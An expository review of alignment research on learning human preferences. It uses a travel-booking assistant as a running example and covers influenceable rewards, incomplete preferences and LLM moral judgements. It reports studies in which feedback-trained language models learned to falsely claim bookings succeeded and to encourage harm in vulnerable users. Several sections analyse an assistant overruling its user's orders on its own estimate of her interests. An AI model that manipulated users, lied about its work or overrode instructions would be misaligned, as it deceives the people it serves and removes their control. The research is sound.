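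*This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, a post that uses an older name for assistance games, argues that these games can have the same fault. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel to a woman's home or her office, and the office takes more energy. If "home is right" means only that she says "home" when asked, the robot gains by forcing her to say it. A better model would treat her answer as an effect of what she wants, so an answer that the robot had forced would be no evidence of her preference. But the robot would also have to recognise when it had pressured her, which is harder with a leading question than with a threat.

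A learning process avoids this fault when it treats values as facts settled before the system acts. For example, nothing the assistant does this afternoon can change what Ada wanted this morning, but what it books for her may affect what she wants next month.

### When the system changes the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function depends on her current state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. If the assistant's goal is her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health. She may end up truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

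Ada's trips show how such an incentive arises. Suppose the flight is full all season and she cares about speed. The assistant can book the coach every time, which is worth 8 to her per trip, or it can book the train and keep telling her how much she has saved. The first train journey is worth 2 to her, but after that she cares about cost and values each journey at 10. If we can compare the two columns of her table, persuasion yields 2 + 10(n − 1) over n trips, which is more than the coach's 8n when n is at least five. By her original preferences, it yields only 2n.

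The assistant in this example is certain about what Ada wants now, what she would come to want, and how to bring that change about. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows all of this, and it still has to decide which preferences to serve. A probability distribution over Ada's preferences can't settle that, because she has both sets of preferences, at different times.

They compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

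| What the system maximises | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction with everything, by her final preferences | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Satisfaction with everything, by her initial preferences | Can lock those preferences in and leave her unhappy |
| Satisfaction by the preferences she would have had without the system | Can't help her to improve on them, and can still influence her |
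| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how her preferences would have developed | May leave little to do except nothing |
| Satisfaction with the next step only | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody must choose the set, and the system may still push her away from it |
| Improvements on inaction by the standard of every set of preferences she could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

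Two of these objectives use a target that the system can't influence. One is the person's initial preferences, which are fixed before the system acts. The other is the preferences she would have had without the system, which are much like those in the counterfactual repair. The system therefore has no reason to tamper with its target, but it may still have a reason to change the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there after he has come to hate it. Similarly, if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system starts, it will keep showing them to him and will draw him back if he loses interest.

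Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. If the assistant plans only four trips ahead, it no longer gains by persuading Ada. But clickbait attracts people immediately and loses their trust later, so a short-sighted recommender has more reason to use it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a system that often does nothing or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic about the second option, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

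### Evidence from people and language models

People's answers change even when no system is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions twice in every session. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their answer to the same question between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the question was hard. Some seemed to consider fewer factors over time, while others varied more randomly. A system should follow a considered change of mind and ignore the effects of tiredness, but Keswani and colleagues found that the two are hard to tell apart from choices alone.

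Asking people what they prefer can change their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, and that the effect is strongest when their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. If Ada has no firm view about coaches and trains, asking her to pick one may create the preference that the assistant then records.

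The most direct evidence that training can teach a system to manipulate feedback comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking.

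In another task, simulated users discussed problems such as drug use with a therapy chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of them would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and give them that encouragement, while treating the rest appropriately. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

A false confirmation would change what Ada believes about her booking but not what she wants, so a system that modelled what she could see would not be misled by her thumbs-up. Training a model directly to earn high ratings does not include modelling what the user can see. The users in these experiments were language models that the researchers had set up to give exploitable feedback. The results therefore show that such training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so with real people.

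Researchers are already testing models that keep learning from their users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained one model online over 1,500 interactions and introduced a new preference every 500. In a separate test, the model reversed what it had learned when the user's preference changed. But the researchers set the preferences, so the tests measured whether the model could follow a change, not whether it would try to cause one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that personalised systems might cause such changes through "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become its users' preferences, but it does not report a case of this.

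Experiments with people have begun to measure parts of this process. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. It separately measures how readily models use manipulative tactics and how much those tactics change people's beliefs and behaviour. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study from Google DeepMind, 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation, although people with personalised models differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. However, the comparison group also used a model every day. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, and measuring that would require a group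 with no assistant.

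## Whether people have a single set of preferences to discover

If asking Ada a question can create the preference that her answer seems to report, the assistant's earlier probability of 0.6 for "speed" may not have been about a preference she already had. Preference uncertainty is a kind of factual uncertainty only if the preference already exists.

### The case that preferences are facts

Preferences can be facts about Ada even if she has no table of utilities in her head, because she needs only stable tendencies to choose some things over others. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between gambles satisfy four axioms, some utility function represents those choices. Such a function would summarise Ada's tendencies.

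This view can attribute inconsistent answers to noise, false beliefs or temptation. It also allows Ada to have preferences about questions she has never considered, just as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water. Her preference could be whatever she would choose if she were well informed and had time to think. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends a method that fits this idea. The method treats many human errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly, and gives more weight to choices that people made after longer thought.

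However, one of the four axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. The theorem therefore assumes that her preferences have no gaps, so it can't show that they have none. "What she would choose after thinking" also refers to a single preference only if every reasonable way of thinking leads her to the same answer.

### Answers that depend on the question

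In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. A second group chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. They read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, and that the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain programme.

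The programmes have the same outcomes in both versions, so no utility function over those outcomes explains both results. If the two groups were alike, the wording changed the answers of at least half the people. A defender of settled preferences can say that one version distorted what people really wanted, but the experiment doesn't show which.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from research of this kind that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. They propose a three-step model of decisions, in which a person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Ada might judge reliably which trip is faster and which is cheaper, but weigh speed against cost differently each time somebody asks. An assistant that learned only her final choices would miss her stable judgments about speed and cost.

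### Torn or indifferent

Suppose Ada can't decide between the flight and the train. If she were indifferent, any improvement to the train would make her choose it. The assistant finds her the same train for £10 less. She prefers the cheaper ticket to the original one but still can't decide between it and the flight, so it seems that she wasn't indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "preferential gap", a pair of options where a person neither prefers one nor values them equally.

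Ada might instead have a settled preference that she doesn't know about, or the differences might be too small for her to notice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* distinguishes failing to notice a difference from being torn between values, and a larger improvement can help tell them apart. If Ada has one utility function but can't detect gaps of 1 or less, an improvement to the train worth more than 2 must settle her choice. If she judges trips separately by the speed and cost columns of her table, an improvement worth 3 in both columns leaves the train at 5 for speed, still below the flight's 10, so she would notice the improvement but remain torn. This test can't rule out a settled preference she is unaware of.

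Some philosophers regard such gaps as irrational because other people could exploit them. Ada might swap the discounted train ticket for the flight, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swap the flight for a full-price train ticket for the same reason. She would end up with a ticket she likes less than the one she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues endorse the reply that Ada can protect herself by refusing any offer she likes less than something she has already turned down. She would then refuse the full-price ticket. They also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people.

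Some gaps may come from values that have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality cannot all be ranked on one scale. On this view, no correct set of weights exists for more data to reveal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

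### Which function, or whether there is one

In a distribution over complete utility functions, every hypothesis implies that Ada prefers the flight, prefers the train or is indifferent. The probabilities of these three possibilities add up to 1, so the possibility that she is torn gets no probability. A probability of 0.5 for each preference means that she has one and the assistant doesn't know which. If the assistant were certain that she was torn, no distribution over complete functions could represent that certainty.

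The omission affects whether the assistant should ask her. The assistant valued a truthful answer at 2 because it expected to learn which column of the table was hers. If both columns are hers and she says "speed" only because someone pressed her, the assistant books the flight, which scores 10 on speed and 0 on cost. The coach would have scored 8 on each.

The assistant can avoid this error and still use probabilities if some of its hypotheses contain more than one utility function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes a system that learns an ordinary Bayesian posterior over lists of utility functions. In a simulation, the system saw 100 choices by a person with two utility functions, who could select several options when none was clearly better. It recovered how each function ranked the options, but not the functions' exact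 values. However, the researchers had told the system that there were two functions, and a real learner would have to infer the number.

### Choosing with a set of utility functions

Under the simplest rule for a set of utility functions, option a is better than option b only if every function in the set ranks a above b. The system removes any option that is worse than another by this rule.

For Ada's trip, the rule removes none of the three services, because each beats each of the others on either speed or cost. It would remove a bus worth 5 for speed and 6 for cost, since the coach beats it on both. It would also remove the option of booking nothing, if that is worth 0 on both, so the assistant should book one of the three services, but the rule doesn't determine which.

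Another rule keeps each option that is best under at least one function. It keeps the flight and the train but removes the coach, which averaging selects. If the set of functions also includes weighted mixtures of the two, the rule keeps the coach as well, because the coach is best when the weight on speed is between 0.25 and 0.8. Whether the rule keeps the coach therefore depends on whether Ada is torn between only the two extreme rankings or also all the compromises between them.

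Either way, the assistant needs another rule if it can't reach Ada. It could choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best option across the functions. This would be the coach, which falls short by at most 2, compared with 8 for the train and 10 for the flight. But this rule compares sizes across the columns, so rescaling one of them can change the result. Spizzirri objects more generally that keeping several objectives only postpones the weighing, because when the system has to act, it must use an implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. The objection is sound, but postponement is still useful because the system can rule out bad options immediately and leave the hard choice to Ada if she is available.

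When developers collect data, they often hide gaps in people's preferences by making them choose between two answers even when they can't rank them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* works out what happens if a person has two utility functions and weighs them differently from one forced choice to the next. Suppose the weight Ada puts on speed averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.11. She takes the flight over the train whenever the weight is above 0.556, which happens about 66 per cent of the time. A system that uses the noisy-choice formula would conclude that she prefers the flight and often makes mistakes, even though she makes none.

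Ada's choices would differ from a careless person's when one coach is better on both speed and cost. If it is worth 1 more than the other on both scales, a torn but careful Ada always picks it, while someone with a single utility function and a β of 0.1 picks it only 52 per cent of the time. Developers could include such comparisons, or let people answer that they can't choose.

### Ranked utilities

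A person may also refuse to trade one value for any amount of another. Suppose Ada can tell the assistant to stop booking trips, and obeying is worth 50 while each booking is worth up to 10. With six trips left to book, the assistant could gain up to 60 by ignoring her, and a long enough list of trips would outweigh any finite value for obedience. An infinite value would not work either, because infinity plus 8 equals infinity plus 10, so the assistant could no longer rank one booking above another.

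Ranked utilities solve this by giving each option a list of numbers instead of a single total. The assistant first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and compares the quality of the bookings only if there is a tie. Mathematicians call such utilities "non-Archimedean" because no number of gains in a lower-ranked value adds up to a gain in a higher-ranked one. Ranked utilities represent a person who can always decide but has no rate of exchange between two of her values. They don't represent a person who is torn, since they still put every pair of options in order or make them equal.

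Ranked utilities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. If safety ranked above everything else, the assistant would book whichever service had the lowest accident risk, even if the difference were one in a billion, and would almost never consider speed or cost. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives a similar example of a robot that is told never to kill anyone and refuses to drive because every journey carries some risk. The paper therefore applies ranked utilities mainly to shutdown instructions, which are relatively clear and have consequences that engineers can prepare for.

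### From impossible rankings to uncertain ones

Conflicts between moral principles provide a different argument against a single complete utility function. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about which populations are better than others. One theorem shows that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy four plausible principles at once.

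In the first of four populations, everyone has an excellent life. In the second, those people are even better off, but there are also a very large number of added people whose lives are barely worth living. One principle implies that the second population is no worse than the first. The third is the same size as the second, but everyone has the same welfare, slightly above that of the added people. A principle against inequality implies that the third is at least as good as the second if enough people were added. The fourth is better than the third because everyone has slightly higher welfare, though their lives are still barely worth living. The fourth must therefore be better than the first. But under the remaining principle, some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, and the first population could be that one.

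Eckersley argues that learning the ranking from people wouldn't help, because their choices between pairs of populations would contain the same conflict. One could reject a principle, but he considers it irresponsible to build that choice into a system while people disagree about which to reject. He would instead make the objective uncertain, and he gives two ways to do this.

The system can leave some comparisons open, but it must leave open at least two of the four, because if only one were open, the other three would determine it. Alternatively, the system can assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 0.25 or more. For a cycle of n principles, at least one must be 1/n or more.

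Eckersley lists several ways to act when a comparison is open, including doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option. He thinks probabilities guide action more easily. For example, a system could take the option most likely to be best if it leads the next by a set margin, and otherwise ask. But this rule can go wrong for Ada's trip. With a probability of 0.72 for "speed", the flight has a 72 per cent chance of being best, the train 28 per cent and the coach none. If the required margin is 30 percentage points, the assistant books the flight without asking. The rule can never select a good compromise such as the coach, because probabilities over rankings don't record how much better one option is than another.

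Eckersley's theorems concern what is right, and nothing about Ada's trip produces such a cycle. His argument applies more directly to his own examples, such as systems that help allocate medical care or assess the risk a defendant poses.

### Norms and roles instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to follow standards suited to its role instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. The people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, not whether they personally want it.

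The standard for a general assistant would be a good human assistant. The AI assistant would not assume it knew what someone wanted, and would recognise that some choices are hard. When a person was torn, it would help her understand the options without trying to decide which was best. It would let her values change without manipulating them, and might refuse to help her harm others.

People who weigh speed and cost differently could still agree on rules for a travel assistant, such as explaining the trade-off when it can reach the customer and booking a refundable compromise when it can't. The assistant would still have to learn what each customer wants, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept, so it would still face preference uncertainty within its role. Norms can also conflict. Spizzirri points out that an instruction to be "helpful and harmless" describes a conflict between two values without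 resolving it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their proposal as a research agenda and leave society to decide what the standards should be.

### When a distribution is close enough

A distribution over complete functions can be a useful approximation even if nobody has a complete function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow decisions such as travel planning, where people are usually willing to trade one value for another. If Ada is torn between speed and cost, the assistant's average still favours the coach, which is a sensible compromise.

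The approximation is more dangerous for decisions that shape a person's life. An assistant helping Ada choose a country might calculate that one scored slightly higher on average, then steer her towards it in every conversation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that such a system could push people towards particular careers or forms of society before they had formed a preference.

More data can also make the approximation worse. Suppose Ada is torn, has to choose between the flight and the train ten times, and takes the flight seven times, about as often as her varying weights predict. With even starting odds and β at 0.1, the assistant raises the probability of "speed" to 0.98 and books the flight, even though Ada would choose the coach over the flight 97 per cent of the time. Adding mixtures of speed and cost to the hypotheses wouldn't correct the error, because the mixture that best fits those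 ten choices still puts all the weight on speed. The assistant would have avoided the error if some of the choices had included the coach, or if Ada had been able to say that she couldn't decide.

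## Where learned values and human choices diverge

An assistant that has misread Ada will eventually get an order from her that conflicts with what it has inferred. Suppose she has chosen the flight over the train twice, which puts the probability of "speed" at 0.87, and now tells the assistant to book the train. If the assistant treats the order as one more noisy choice among the three services, with β at 0.1, the probability falls only to 0.74. The expected value is then 7.4 for the flight, 8 for the coach and 4.1 for the train, so the assistant books the coach instead. But people may take more care over orders than over clicks. If β for the order is 0.4, the probability of "speed" falls to 0.21 and the assistant books the train.

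Researchers also study how the choices of trained language models differ from those of people who face the same options. These studies test what a model picks when the choice is its own, which is a different matter from Ada's order conflicting with what a system believes about her. A model could pick quite differently from most people and still predict Ada's wishes well.

### Why Ada's order might be a surprise

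Ada may not know that a rail strike has begun. The assistant can check this without knowing anything about her values, by looking at what the booking page showed her or asking how long she expects the journey to take. If she says three hours and the journey takes nine under the strike timetable, she has a false belief. The assistant should tell her about the strike and then do as she says. If she still wants the train, not knowing about the strike doesn't explain her order.

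Ada may also have slipped or given in to temptation. She will usually catch a slip if the assistant reads the order back to her, so it should ask her to confirm. If she was tempted, she may confirm the order anyway, but a pattern will show over time. For example, she might order the train only when a banner offers £10 off for the next five minutes, then complain about the journey. If she once asked the assistant to stop her from doing this, it can remind her of that. Otherwise it should probably place the order. Telling a bias from a preference takes human judgement, as *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* notes, and Ada's judgement is the most relevant to how she responds to banners.

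An assistant that overlooks temptation makes the opposite error. Gormann and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system trained on behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. Such an assistant would decide that Ada likes slow trains on special offer and look for more of them.

If Ada is unsure of her own values, her choices may look exactly like those of someone who has settled how much each value matters. But an unsure person looks for information. She reads reviews, asks friends, puts off the decision and changes her order when she learns something. The assistant should explain the trade-off and share any relevant information it has. If she has to decide today, it should choose an option she can still change, such as a refundable ticket, when placing her order.

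The remaining possibility is that Ada is right and the assistant is wrong. Signs of this are that her orders keep differing from its predictions in the same way, that she repeats them after hearing all the facts, and that she is happy with the trips afterwards. In that case, the assistant should comply and treat the orders as evidence against its model of her.

This explanation deserves more weight when a language model made the inference. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied software agents that read a person's description of what she wants, ask a language model for numbers such as how much she would pay for an item, and fit a utility function to the answers. In examples with flights, flats and hotels, they found large and persistent inconsistencies in the answers of six models. Suppose a model estimates that Ada would pay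 £20 to travel by coach instead of by train and £30 to fly instead of taking the coach, but only £35 to fly instead of taking the train. If a pound is worth the same to her throughout, the first two numbers imply that the third should be £50, so no utility function fits all three. If an agent fits one anyway and overrules Ada, it may be acting on its own error.

### What a robot loses by always obeying

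A designer could avoid these judgements by making the assistant follow every order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out how much reward this would lose. In each round of their model, a person orders one of several actions and a robot decides whether to carry it out. They share a reward, which is a weighted sum of the action's features, such as its speed and price. Only the person knows the weights, and her orders follow the noisy-choice formula. The paper compares an obedient robot, which carries out every order, with one that estimates the weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that scores best under its estimate.

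Milli and colleagues call the second robot's expected gain over obedience its "autonomy advantage". This advantage is never negative if the robot uses the mean of a correct posterior, because obeying is always one of its options and in each round it takes the option with the highest expected reward given everything it has seen. When Ada orders the train and β is 0.1, the advantage of booking the coach is 8 − 4.1 = 3.9. The best robot is fully obedient only if the person never makes a mistake. With an imperfect person, it eventually learns to follow her orders only when they are the best ones available, so it can't earn the extra reward while obeying every order.

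In their simulations, each round offered ten actions with ten features, and the researchers drew the features and the person's weights at random. The estimating robot earned more than the obedient one, and it obeyed less as it learned more. When the simulated person made more mistakes, the robot eventually gained more but took longer to do so, because her orders were noisier evidence of what she wanted.

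These gains depend on how the robot estimates the weights. Milli and colleagues compared the posterior mean with a point estimate, the set of weights that makes the person's orders most probable. They found that a robot using the point estimate is more obedient at the start. It follows any first order that would be best under some set of weights, provided that the designer sets a very high limit on the size of the weights. A robot using the posterior mean may refuse the same order because its prior makes those weights unlikely.

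With the point estimate, a wrong β also does not affect the ranking of actions, because it changes only the size of the estimated weights. With the posterior mean, β also determines how much the person's orders count relative to the prior, so a wrong β can change what the robot does. A robot with the right prior and the right β does best with the posterior mean. The argument for using the point estimate instead is that designers will often get the prior or β wrong.

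### When the robot's model lacks a feature

Suppose Ada can choose between three trains. One is slow and expensive, one is fast and cheap, and the third is exactly halfway between them in speed and cost but has a quiet carriage. She asks her assistant to book the third because she wants to work. If the assistant's model contains only speed and cost, no weights, positive or negative, make that train the outright best, so an assistant that maximises its estimate will never book it, however often she asks.

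In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could earn less reward than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant features did much less damage. Robots with these features were more obedient than a robot with the true model, but they still reached the full autonomy advantage eventually. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards a model with too many features.

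They also give the robot a way to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and, for each one, checks whether a robot that had seen only that order and used the point estimate would have followed it. Ada's order for the halfway train would fail this check. If the model has the right features, almost every order should pass. If many fail, the robot assumes that features are missing and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when none were.

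The check looks for missing features and may not catch other faults. The person in this model knows exactly what she wants, and her mistakes are random. A real person who believes the same false thing every time, or who hasn't decided what she wants, could mislead a robot that passes the check. No real people took part in the study. Milli and colleagues think that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that robots with today's imperfect models of people should err on the side of obedience.

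### Values people have not reached yet

Suppose Ada has never thought about the emissions from flying, and would give up flying if she did. A system that learns only from her bookings will infer that emissions don't matter to her, which fits every booking she has made. If behaviour reflects only the values people hold now, a system that learns from behaviour can't discover the values they would hold after more thought. Likewise, a system trained on a society that kept slaves would have learned that slavery was acceptable. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, write that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

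One reply is that behaviour includes how people respond to arguments. If Ada stopped eating meat after she read about farming, that is evidence of what she would do if she read about aviation. The system can also give her the information and see whether she changes her bookings. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers another reply. It accepts that people care about much more than they can show in their actions, but argues that human values have a rational structure, so a system can infer some of a person's values from others. If Ada insulated her house to reduce its emissions, she would probably care about the emissions from her flights too.

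These replies are weaker if Ada's conclusion depends on which arguments she hears first, because a system that chooses the arguments would influence what it is supposed to learn. She may also weigh her own doubts badly, and a system that copies how she weighs them will copy the mistake. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that a competent person should currently be highly uncertain about morality and therefore keep her options open. A system that serves such a person has reason to do the same, even if it can accurately predict what she would choose today.

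### Choices or informed preferences

If an assistant tells Ada about the strike and then follows her order, it respects her choice and serves her informed preference, or what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. These two aims conflict when the assistant can't tell her anything, or when she has heard everything and it still thinks she is wrong.

The argument for informed preferences is that people choose things to get what they want. A woman who reaches for the wrong medicine bottle doesn't want what is in it, so a bystander who lets her drink it does not help her.

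One reason to respect Ada's choice is that she knows things about her life that the assistant doesn't know, such as that she hopes to meet a friend on the train. Her order is also on record, while her informed preference is only the assistant's own estimate, so nobody can easily check whether the assistant served her well by acting on it. And she may also care about deciding for herself, in which case a flight booked against her instructions is worth less to her than the same flight booked at her request.

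Suppose there is a strike, the coach is full, and Ada orders the train. With probability p, she hasn't heard about the strike, in which case the flight is worth 10 to her and the train 2. Otherwise, she has her own reason for taking the train, and the train is worth 10 and the flight 2. Telling her about the strike always leads to the right booking, but the interruption subtracts 1 from its value.

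| What the assistant does | Expected value | If p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Books the train as ordered | 10 − 8p | 4.4 |
| Books the flight instead | 2 + 8p | 7.6 |
| Tells her, then follows her order | 9 | 9 |

Silently overruling Ada is better than telling her, but only if p is above 0.875. If being overruled bothers her more than being interrupted, telling her is better for any value of p.

If the assistant can't reach her and she doesn't mind being overruled, it should book the flight when p is above one half. But p comes from its model of her, and if that model doesn't account for friends on trains, p will be too high. That risk is the practical reason to favor obedience even if informed preferences are what ultimately count. A designer could require a probability much higher than one half before the assistant overrides an order, and could limit overrides to bookings that Ada can cancel.

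If Ada knows about the strike, confirms the order and has plainly understood it, the assistant has little evidence that she is mistaken. Its continued disagreement is at least as good a sign that its own model is wrong as that she is, so it should book the train. This reasoning applies to choices that mainly affect her. If an order would harm somebody else, that person's preferences matter too, however well informed hers are.

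### Language models and people given the same options

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the spread of models' moral judgements with the spread of people's. They took 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Commenters had made 51,776 judgements, about 32 per dilemma. Because models may have memorised the forum, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer recognised as coming from there. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, and the researchers compared the models' shares of "acceptable" verdicts with the commenters' shares.

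The average difference between the two shares ranged from 0.23 to 0.34, depending on the model. The models matched the commenters well when nearly all of them agreed. When the commenters were almost evenly divided, the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models. Even the best models often settled on a single verdict in these cases, usually "acceptable". A model that always gave the same verdict would differ from an even split by 0.5, so the models must have varied their answers to some of these dilemmas.

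The models' responses also contained a narrower range of reasons than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in both into 60 types. Each group's ten most common types accounted for 81.6 per cent of mentions in the models' responses and 35.2 per cent in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of mentions in the models' responses and 5.5 per cent in people's.

Pooling the answers of all ten models had given the best result so far, an average difference of 0.22. The difference fell to 0.08 when the researchers told the models which values to consider, using profiles drawn from the commenters' own reasons. The models can therefore produce something close to the human spread if the prompt supplies it. The human judgments came from people who choose to judge strangers on Reddit, and they may not represent anyone else.

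Other studies have found models giving one answer where people's answers vary. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2024 study by Takemoto, in which larger models' preferences were close to people's overall preferences but almost deterministic, while people's were graded. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) ran 576 combinations of model and dilemma 100 times each, and in 52.4 per cent of them the model picked the same option every time. The figure was 63.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 32.6 per cent for Mistral Large under the same settings. The figure was also higher for choices between saving many people and saving few (70.3 per cent) than for choices between young and old (40.1 per cent).

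Agreement with a majority can hide this difference. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found that models' answers matched people's quick, intuitive votes on 100 dilemmas 62 to 88 per cent of the time. But a model that always sides with the majority scores perfectly on a question that divides people 55 to 45, even though it never gives the answer that 45 per cent prefer.

Models can differ from people in their average judgements as well as in the spread of those judgements. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of US adults. Most models gave more weight than the sample did to moral concerns associated with liberals, and less to those associated with conservatives. More capable models from the major developers were further from the sample. One explanation the study offers is that loyalty often conflicts with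 honesty, which developers train for directly. It also cautions against strong conclusions from a single sample. The larger models Takemoto tested, however, were close to people's overall preferences, so whether more capable models are more like people seems to depend on the questions and on which people answer them.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the considerations that people and models listed for the same cases. Points that only people raised were more often about consequences, harm or benefit, while points that only models raised were more often about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. The researchers chose the 100 cases, out of 500, that seemed to have the most points raised only by people, so the result describes the kinds of points each side missed but not how often.

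### What a spread of answers measures

The share of people who choose an option and the share of runs in which a model chooses it are different quantities. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) makes them comparable by treating the pooled answers of 132 people as if they came from one respondent. But if 60 per cent of people choose an option, it doesn't follow that each person would choose it 60 per cent of the time, since most may have firm views and disagree with each other.

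The spread of a model's answers also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. In Russo and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini's average difference from people was 0.25 at a temperature of 1 and 0.34 at a temperature of 0. The model and the dilemmas were the same, so the change isn't evidence about its values.

A system that always gives the same answer may still be uncertain. An assistant that gives "speed" a probability of 0.72 will book the coach every time. To find out whether a model represents people's disagreement, researchers would have to ask it how people are divided or offer it a compromise. This matters because millions of people may ask the same model for advice. If it always gives the majority's answer, the minority's view may disappear from the advice, even though each answer is defensible on its own.

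### From a model's choices to its values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the strongest claim about models' own values. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and fitted a mean and a variance to each outcome. They found that larger models' choices fitted a utility function better, and that in the largest models preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

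Their best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated this rate, which the model did not state, from utility curves of the form U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives saved. Because the curves are logarithmic, a modest difference in fitted utility becomes a large ratio of lives. For example, if a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, since ln(10) ≈ 2.3.

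Mazeika and colleagues used a language model to simulate both the politicians in their political comparison and a citizens' assembly, so no people answered the questions the models were asked. They retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the simulated assembly's preferences, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. This shows that training can change a model's choices, but not how far those choices were from real people's.

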